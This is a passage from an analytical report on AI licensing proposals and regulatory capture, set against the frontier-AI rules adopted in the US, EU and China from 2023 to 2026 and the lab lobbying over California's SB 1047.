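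Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of the year, but Congress did not enact the plan. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the plan as not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), based on a copy from September 2024.

The accusers have some support, since two companies asked for licences and two senators proposed them within four months. But this was regulatory capture only if the companies influenced the senators, and the idea had other sources. Graham raised the comparison with nuclear plants himself. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says its executive director told a House committee in June that the country might need a body "to license AI software". Altman's request probably made licensing more respectable among legislators,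 but some of them already wanted a regulator.

### The case against licensing

Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, rejected licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued first that it would be hard to enforce. Malicious developers would train models without a licence, so governments would have to monitor datacentres for large training runs. But training gets cheaper every year. The cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. To keep detecting equally capable models, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation.

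Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could train Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, for less than $1 million. Its developers had used 384 specialised chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the hourly rental prices they quote, this would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million before bulk discounts. They concluded that requiring a licence for the most powerful models would gain a few years' delay at most.

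Kapoor and Narayanan also thought licences would concentrate the industry and so make some risks worse. If thousands of applications ran on the same model, one security flaw would affect them all. If every employer screened applicants with the same system, a person rejected once might be rejected everywhere. A few companies would gain great influence over what people may say to chatbots and what opinions they hear back. Kapoor and Narayanan said the campaign for licences could itself "be seen as regulatory capture". If it succeeded, AI companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

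Supporters of licensing replied that it is hard for licences to be both unenforceable and a barrier to competitors, because a licence that keeps competitors out must be working to some extent. They added that a ban on unlicensed models would at least reduce the number of people using them, and that worries about concentration did not answer the argument that AI might cause human extinction.

The reply answers the strongest form of each objection, but weaker forms of both can be true. A licence might stop universities and law-abiding start-ups while criminals and hostile governments ignored it. The public would then lose competition and gain little safety. How likely that is depends on whether governments can detect large training runs. Altman pointed out that few companies make the necessary chips and that the United States has power over them. OpenAI proposed tracking computing power and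 electricity use. Those methods are much more plausible for a giant training run than for one the size of Falcon's.

Falling costs would also eventually bring Altman's promise to spare small companies into conflict with his reason for wanting licences. If regulators set the threshold at the computing power of a $100 million training run, and costs then fell as fast as they did for image recognition, a developer could produce an equally capable model seven years later for about $2.3 million. The regulators could lower the threshold, which would bring start-ups into the licensing regime, or leave it alone and let anyone build a model they had once considered too dangerous to leave unlicensed. Altman told Ossoff that the threshold "could go up or down", but he did not say which he would choose in this case.

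Critics also raised objections that had little to do with capture. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licences alone are insufficient, especially if they apply only above a certain scale. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict existing agencies, and favoured incident reports and outside audits with government oversight. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* found that the approval process for drugs would suit frontier AI poorly in several ways if governments simply copied it.

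### Evidence that safety was a pretext

Twelve days before Altman testified, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked internal Google document under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, and reported that it had circulated inside the company since early April. Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI were both losing their advantage to open-source models such as Meta's LLaMA, which had leaked to the public earlier that year.

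The memo shows that someone at a leading lab saw open models as a serious commercial threat just before the calls for licences. That makes the accusation of a pretext slightly more credible. Patel and Ahmad warned readers that the document was one employee's opinion. Hassabis, in an interview that TechYes quotes, said he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. Sernau recommended that Google learn from open-source developers and work with them. He also worked for Google, while the companies that asked for licences were OpenAI and Microsoft.

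In March 2023 Sutskever admitted that OpenAI's secrecy was due more to competition than to safety. This is better evidence, because he was the company's chief scientist. The GPT-4 technical report, in a passage that downes.ca reproduces, also gave both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model. Altman told the senators in his written testimony that OpenAI offered its most powerful models only as online services "in part to protect its intellectual property".

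Altman disclosed this commercial motive to the senators he was asking to introduce licensing, which is some evidence against deception. Still, legislators had good reason to be careful. A law requiring secrecy would force open competitors to change their whole way of working, but would take nothing from a company that already keeps its models secret to protect its business.

Microsoft's position was even more favourable, because it would have gained as an investor if licences protected OpenAI, and it rented out the kind of datacentre that Smith wanted governments to license. Smith wrote that other operators could qualify, including developers with their own datacentres, but Microsoft would have found the security requirements easier to meet than a new entrant would.

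When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman replied that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models because of the cost. He saw danger in that, but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. His answer comes close to the cartel of government-approved companies that Andreessen described three weeks later. But Altman attributed the small number to the cost of training, which would have limited competition with or without licences.

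Commercial benefit is weak evidence that the labs' safety concerns were a pretext, because licences would have helped OpenAI and Microsoft just as much whether or not their executives feared AI. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence that would differ between them.

### Evidence that the fear was real

Early warnings are one such kind of evidence, because people had less to gain from them. Altman said in written testimony that OpenAI's founders created it in 2015 to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but that is the company's own later account. His personal blog is a better source. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote there that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in a second post he asked governments to regulate its development. He could not have been protecting ChatGPT, which came out more than seven years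 later.

The second post gives more reason to suspect capture. In it, Altman hoped that regulation would slow down the bad developers and speed up the good ones, and later that year he helped to found a lab that he presumably counted among the good. He believed in the danger before he had a product to protect, but from the beginning he also thought that the right people should develop advanced AI first.

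Academics outside the labs also supported strict rules. Marcus, who had founded AI companies but worked for none of the frontier labs, wanted a new cabinet-level organisation and a safety review before any company released a product to 100 million people. He wanted the authorities to be able to recall products too. His proposal would have affected ChatGPT and its successors much sooner than Altman's plan, which would not have covered any model then on the market.

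That difference matters when weighing the exemptions as evidence of good faith. They made it harder to use licences against small firms, and OpenAI deserves some credit for offering them repeatedly and in public. But the licence would also have put no burden on OpenAI in 2023, so asking for it is weaker evidence than a company's response to an actual bill that would burden it, such as California's SB 1047, which the labs had to respond to in 2024.

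Marcus, who sat beside Altman, also told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent. But in August 2024 he wrote in The Guardian that he and the Senate had probably been played. Both impressions are weak evidence, since an outsider can't reliably tell what a chief executive believes from his manner. Altman also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. That removes one financial motive, but a chief executive can want power or success for his company without owning shares.

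Altman's later testimony is ambiguous too. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to Congress in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow down American AI. Critics can reasonably say that he asked for regulation when it was popular and stopped when it wasn't. But he had raised the same concern in 2023. When Welch asked him about the dangers of a new agency, he first mentioned the risk that China or another country might overtake the United States. His change of emphasis could have been cynical, or he could have held both worries all along.

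### Sincere and self-interested at once

Sutskever seems to have cared about both safety and competition in 2023, and to have said so. In March he said that competition was a stronger reason than safety for OpenAI's secrecy. In May he signed the proposal for an international authority. In November he took part in the board's removal of Altman, and anonymous sources told Fortune (2023) that AI safety was central to the dispute. The reports may be incomplete, but someone who cared only about OpenAI's commercial position would probably not have helped remove its successful chief executive.

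Self-interest can also affect which solution a sincere person prefers. Someone who fears advanced AI might support licences, lawsuits, tests before release or an end to development. The head of a lab is likely to be more convinced by solutions that keep the lab open. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever considered stopping development, but decided that this would require something like global surveillance, that even surveillance might fail, and that the benefits of superintelligence were too large to give up. Hawley and Marcus, who had no lab to run, preferred lawsuits and reviews of mass-market products, which could have cost OpenAI money almost immediately.

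The record does not support the accusers' claim about the labs' motives as they stated it. There is good evidence that commercial interests influenced OpenAI's and Microsoft's behaviour, and probably which rules they favoured. But there is also evidence, some from before OpenAI existed, that Altman's fear was genuine, and no internal document from 2023 has shown executives privately dismissing the danger they described in public.

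Whether licensing would have been good policy depends on how dangerous models above the threshold were likely to be, whether a licence would have prevented the harm, and how many competitors it would have excluded. The executives' sincerity doesn't affect the strength of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about falling costs or of Anderljung and colleagues' worry about dangerous models spreading.

A company's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word. In 2023 the labs knew far more than any official about what their unreleased models could do, and they were advising on where to set the threshold for a licence. A legislator who distrusted them could have kept the licensing proposal but paid independent scientists to set the threshold and write the tests. Blumenthal came close to suggesting this at the hearing, when he told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies,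 but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em".

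## Did any government make AI labs obtain a licence?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has enacted a law requiring companies to get permission before they train or release a general-purpose AI model. Most of the rules governments adopted require companies to publish safety plans or report to officials. China requires companies to pass an official review before they open a chatbot to the public, though it drafted that rule before Altman testified. The hardest case to classify came in June 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back a new model and OpenAI waited until officials agreed to its release.

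If the authority never replies, a company that needs a licence has to keep waiting, while one that only has to report can go ahead. This is a simple way to tell the two kinds of rule apart. The effect on competition also depends on whom a measure covers, what it requires, whom it exempts and how heavy the penalty is.

### Reports instead of permits

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make demands of private industry. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce when they trained or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters and what they found in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.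 For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Operators of very large computing clusters also had to report.

Biden's order did not require companies to wait for a government response. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so probably no model on the market when he signed the order had crossed its main computing threshold. For open-weight models, the order asked only for a study, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring rather than restricting them.

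Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024) describes the rule that would have made this reporting routine. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order, then less than fifteen months old, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, calls the order a light-touch approach that relied heavily on voluntary commitments, which is fair.

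California then passed a longer-lived version, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Every developer above it must publish basic information about a new model by the day of release and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of their affiliates, must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

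SB 53 has one clause that could stop a release. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published plan. If the plan promises not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, releasing one is illegal. Under a licence the state could set that condition, but under SB 53 the company sets it and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

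New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a licensing rule, because it would have forbidden developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, but a court could have disagreed afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This filing is a form of registration, which Altman had offered as an alternative to a licence in his written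 testimony in 2023.

Much about these laws remains unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### Europe can withdraw a model but does not approve it first

The EU's AI Act goes further than any American law. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that a failure could do damage across the EU. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider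 must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

The Act's duty to report incidents is not entirely clear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the duty depends on what counts as a "serious incident", and that the Act defines the term only for AI systems (the finished products), not for the models inside them.

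The Act exempts open-source models from the duties to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on them. To qualify, a developer must publish the parameters and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence restricts use according to the number of users. This probably rules out Meta's Llama models, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's separate consent. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so developers of open-weight models above that threshold have the same duties as OpenAI.

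None of this is a licence, because a company that has notified the Commission can release its model without waiting for a reply. The Commission also endorsed a voluntary code of practice in 2025. Developers that sign it send officials a safety report by the time the model goes on the market, but they do not wait for approval.

Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability or make the provider withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with doubts about its model might therefore consult the Commission before release, and this could come to feel like applying for a licence. Unlike a licence applicant, though, the company does not need approval to sell. The Commission has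 to find a problem and act on it, so if it is slow, understaffed or unsure, the model stays on sale.

That difference matters a lot to a small company. The Commission cannot keep an AI start-up out of the market by delaying a decision, as the Civil Aeronautics Board could with an airline, although the fear of a later order may discourage investors. The power to order a model's withdrawal works badly against open-weight models, because it does not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

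### A voluntary review, and a model that had to wait

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other "trusted partners", organisations that get a model early. The government would help to choose these partners.

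Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Coverage therefore depends on dangerous abilities, as Altman had preferred in 2023, but outsiders cannot see where the line is drawn. The order sets no compute threshold and does not exempt small companies.

The order also states, in section 3(c), that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A stronger version may have come close to adoption. Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled because he disliked parts of the text. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) calls the earlier version broader and reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks,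 his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. PBS reported that the review period was shorter than some in the industry had expected, though it was unclear how far the two texts differed.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

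The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, makes the best case that this amounted to licensing. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together did. Officials decided who could use GPT-5.6 and when the public could have it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had reason to fear refusing.

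The argument is strong for the summer of 2026. A company that postpones a launch at an official's request and resumes it when the official agrees has, in practice, asked for permission. Section 3(c) is a weak answer because it limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and the Commerce Department used its separate powers over exports against Anthropic.

It's less clear that OpenAI would have faced a penalty for going ahead. No official is known to have threatened one, and OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the government's concern or thought good relations were worth a twelve-day wait. The request also came weeks before officials finished the framework, so it shows how the administration behaved in an emergency, not how the framework works. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and persistent critic of Trump, does not oppose all restrictions.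 It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, under rules that courts could review.

Even if the episode counts as licensing, it doesn't match the prediction of 2023, because officials held back two of the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave their competitors extra time. Competitors would suffer only if the process became established in a form that favoured companies with good access to officials.

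The Trump administration finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the administration previewed it to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to release it. CBS News covered the refusal to publish in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces give one person's opinion.

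A secret threshold puts newcomers at a disadvantage that a published one would not. The newsletter article *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how a voluntary scheme could become compulsory in practice. Because the test is classified, developers can find out whether their models qualify only by approaching the government. Taking part also becomes commercially valuable because the government helps choose who gets early access. The article also considers that the framework might become irrelevant because nothing forces anyone to use it.

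The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) makes the related point that the order is voluntary in form but builds a substantial institution for reviewing models before release. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that enters this review could not sue under it if officials took 60 days instead of 30.

### The accord of September 2026

The other American measure of 2026 is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. Under the accord, each company should put internal controls on its frontier models, have a team check that the controls work, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement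 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with Trump's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards. The companies only "will aim" to have the board committees meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

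None of the four commitments lets an outsider stop a release, and a company that breaks its word faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Each company also hires its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, the chief executive of a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, sees a large loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company would gain from stricter requirements, but anyone can check the weakness she identifies. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

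According to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord to Trump and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and they kept their access to the market. The accord would not help a company keep out rivals, because it imposes no requirements on them. Any case for capture here would be that companies wrote weak rules for themselves.

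### China's review before launch

China's rules come closest to a standing licence. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Any provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials call this filing, but the service opens after the Cyberspace Administration of China has reviewed and accepted the application. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after it cleared the review.

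The review mainly covers content. A technical standard from February 2024 sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 percent on test questions that a model should refuse. The material that developers must screen out includes calls to overthrow the socialist system. Research, internal company use and services for users outside mainland China do not need a filing. A provider that ignores the filing requirement can be made to stop offering its service.

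This rule does not support the accusers' account of how licences come about. Beijing published its draft in April 2023, before OpenAI and Microsoft made their requests, and the rule's purpose was political control rather than protection from catastrophe.

China's experience is relevant to LeCun's claim that a few companies would "inevitably" control AI. By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted 302 generative AI services, and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, were developing advanced models. So a country can require approval before launch and still have many competitors. But the comparison is imperfect, because many of the 302 services probably run on a handful of underlying models, and China controls the public service, not whether a company can train a model or publish its parameters. Requiring a licence to train models might concentrate the market much more.

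### Who bears the cost?

| Measure | Is permission needed? | Whom it covers | What they must do | Main exemptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | No | Models above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological data; very large computing clusters | Report training, security and test results | Everything below the thresholds | $10,000 fine and a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act |
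| EU AI Act (model duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Keep records and publish a data summary; above the threshold, also test models, reduce risks and report incidents | Open-source models, from some duties, below 10^25 FLOP | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
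| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | No | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety plan and model reports; report incidents | Firms with revenue of $500 million or less, from the main duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Much the same as California | Much the same, with incident reports in 72 hours | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million |
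| Trump's Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Not formally | Models above a classified level of cyber ability | May give the government up to 30 days' access | Anyone who does not volunteer | None |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | No | Six signatories | Controls, a safety team, an auditor, a board committee | Everyone else | None |
| China's Interim Measures (since August 2023) | In practice, yes | Public services that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and file before launch | Research and non-public use | Suspension of the service |

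The American and European laws place most of their duties on large companies, because both ways of measuring size apply mainly to them. A compute threshold can be roughly converted into money. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

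Falcon, the open model that Kapoor and Narayanan discussed, was far below both thresholds. Its chips could perform at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so its 553,000 chip-hours of training cannot have used more than about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a sixteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one. A university or start-up that trains a model of this size has no obligations under the AI laws of California or New York.

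A compute threshold can still apply to a small company that trains one very large model. Europe's rule treats a start-up with a 10^25 FLOP model much as it treats Google, and the alternative maximum fine of €15 million weighs more heavily on smaller firms. That figure equals the turnover-based maximum at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, a €15 million fine would take three-quarters of a year's sales, though the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate.

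California avoids most of this problem by adding the revenue test. Shortly before the state adopted the test, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made a broader argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposing that laws on frontier AI cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so the idea was heard in a government hostile to regulation.

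The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over California's revenue threshold, and a negligible share for Google. This is close to the hypothetical audit rule that exempts small firms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore give little support to Casado's forecast. Incumbents could still gain a mild advantage if business customers come to prefer suppliers with published safety plans, as websites kept the largest vendors after the European privacy law. No study has yet measured whether this is happening with AI.

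### Are these rules the first step towards licences?

A defender of the 2023 prediction can accept all of this and reply that governments rarely begin with licences and instead start by requiring reports. Reporting rules create an office, a staff, a legal definition of a frontier model and a list of the companies that make such models. Once those exist, a legislature can change one sentence of the law to make companies get permission before a release instead of only giving notice.

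American drug law developed in this way. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 punished false labels but required no approval. After a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress passed a law in 1938 that made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. They could start selling after 60 days unless the government objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required government approval before a new drug could be sold. The 1938 rule looks much like a 30-day review before release, and an AI disaster could lead to mandatory approval, as thalidomide did.

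The measures of 2026 also leave room for stronger ones. The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Trump administration forced two models off the market only ten days after ruling out a licence, which disproved any prediction in 2025 that an American government friendly to industry would never hold back a model.

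But so far the written rules have become weaker at least as often as stronger. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by signing an order. New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases before the law took effect, and the White House cut back its own order within two weeks. Drug law took 56 years and two public disasters to move from requiring labels to requiring approval, and many disclosure rules never go beyond disclosure. Companies, for example, have published audited accounts for generations without needing a licence to sell each new product.

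For the prediction to come true, governments would also have to do more than replace reporting with permission. A licence that used the present American thresholds would apply to the same few companies that report today. To shut out smaller rivals, legislators would also have to lower the thresholds, or leave them unchanged while computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved every two and a half years, a run of 10^25 FLOP that costs $14 million now would cost $3.5 million in five years, and many more developers would cross the European threshold. The Commission can raise that threshold without new legislation. Leaving it in place while also requiring approval before release would be much better evidence for the prediction than anything governments have adopted so far.

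## Which side did the labs take on SB 1047 and later state laws?

Most of the largest AI companies opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was stricter than the laws California and New York later enacted. Anthropic successfully pressed for a weaker version, then said that version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the rival lab xAI, backed the bill. SB 1047 had thresholds, deadlines and penalties, so the companies' responses to it are better evidence of what they wanted than the 2023 requests for licences.

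### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described such models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

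Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan detailed enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026 it would also have needed an outside audit every year.

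SB 1047 did not require developers to get a licence. They would have judged the risk themselves and had up to 30 days after release to submit their first signed statement of compliance. In May, Wiener (2024) explained in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had rejected licences, automatic liability for harm, and lawsuits by private citizens.

The bill relied on liability for carelessness instead. If a developer broke the rules and harm followed or was imminent, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a later violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, that meant up to $10 million and then up to $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages, and developers could not pass their liability on to customers by contract.

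### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener weakened the bill in mid-August. The earlier version would have made executives sign their safety statements under penalty of perjury and created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to receive the companies' safety documents and issue guidance. Wiener removed both provisions, as the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) describes. He also changed the legal standard, so that developers would have to take "reasonable care", the ordinary test in a negligence case, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk.

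Opponents had emphasized the perjury clause. A letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The clause punished only lying to the state, and Wiener (2024) called the claim false in a reply of 1 July. He still dropped the clause six weeks later.

The change in when the state could act mattered more. Under the earlier text, the attorney general could seek large penalties before any harm had occurred. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* slightly overstates the change by describing the amended bill as ending lawsuits over negligence before a catastrophe. The attorney general could still seek penalties over an imminent threat to public safety, and could at any time ask a court to order a developer to obey the law.

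Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. But the changes to enforcement were substantial, because the state gave up most of its power to punish careless labs before harm occurred. Wald's criticism was more accurate on open source. Wiener exempted people who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model, but the company that published the original still had to take reasonable care to prevent altered copies from causing harm.

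### How the companies responded

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, presented the bill as a way to hold large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power". She saw it as a check on the companies that Andreessen said would benefit from AI regulation.

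Those companies did not want it. On 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the company opposed the bill (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, because weapons risks were a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. That is nearly true. Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans, but he had no specific complaint about the tests, the audits, the shutdown requirement or liability.

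Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. They would have given legal backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to AI research resources and expanded AI education. He also praised Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked five months later.

Google warned that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta made much the same complaint, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Microsoft, which had called for AI licensing in 2023, told KQED that it had no position on the bill and would prefer a federal law.

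Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and demanded safety tests for which no benchmarks existed. Wiener replied that it didn't cover start-ups or ban open-source release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Both had a point. In the final text, the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company could still publish a model. But Meta gave away its Llama models and would have had to consider what other people might do with them, a risk OpenAI could limit by keeping its models on its own servers.

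CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies whose members include Meta and Google, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, citing "untenable liability risks". It gave the example of a developer being held responsible after a third party further trains its published model on data about chemical or nuclear weapons. Mozilla (2024) also warned of harm to open-source developers, in a joint letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which build or distribute open models. Meta therefore shared this worry with three organisations that had no frontier lab of their own to protect.

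### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. In July Hank Dempsey, who led state and local policy at Anthropic (2024), asked him to drop the planned Frontier Model Division. He also wanted the state to act before a catastrophe only if a company had no safety plan, broke its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent danger. Dempsey argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials might require the wrong ones. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

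Dempsey did want to keep liability after a catastrophe. He argued that a developer should share the blame if a poor safety plan contributed to the disaster. A court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on its computer, he wrote, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it, but AI developers can train a model to refuse to help.

One of his requests had little to do with safety: he asked Wiener to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models, which he thought was irrelevant to catastrophic risk and likely to distort the market. Start-ups might have valued the section if it had stopped cloud companies from giving favoured customers lower prices. Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies, had invested in Anthropic. The final bill does not contain the section.

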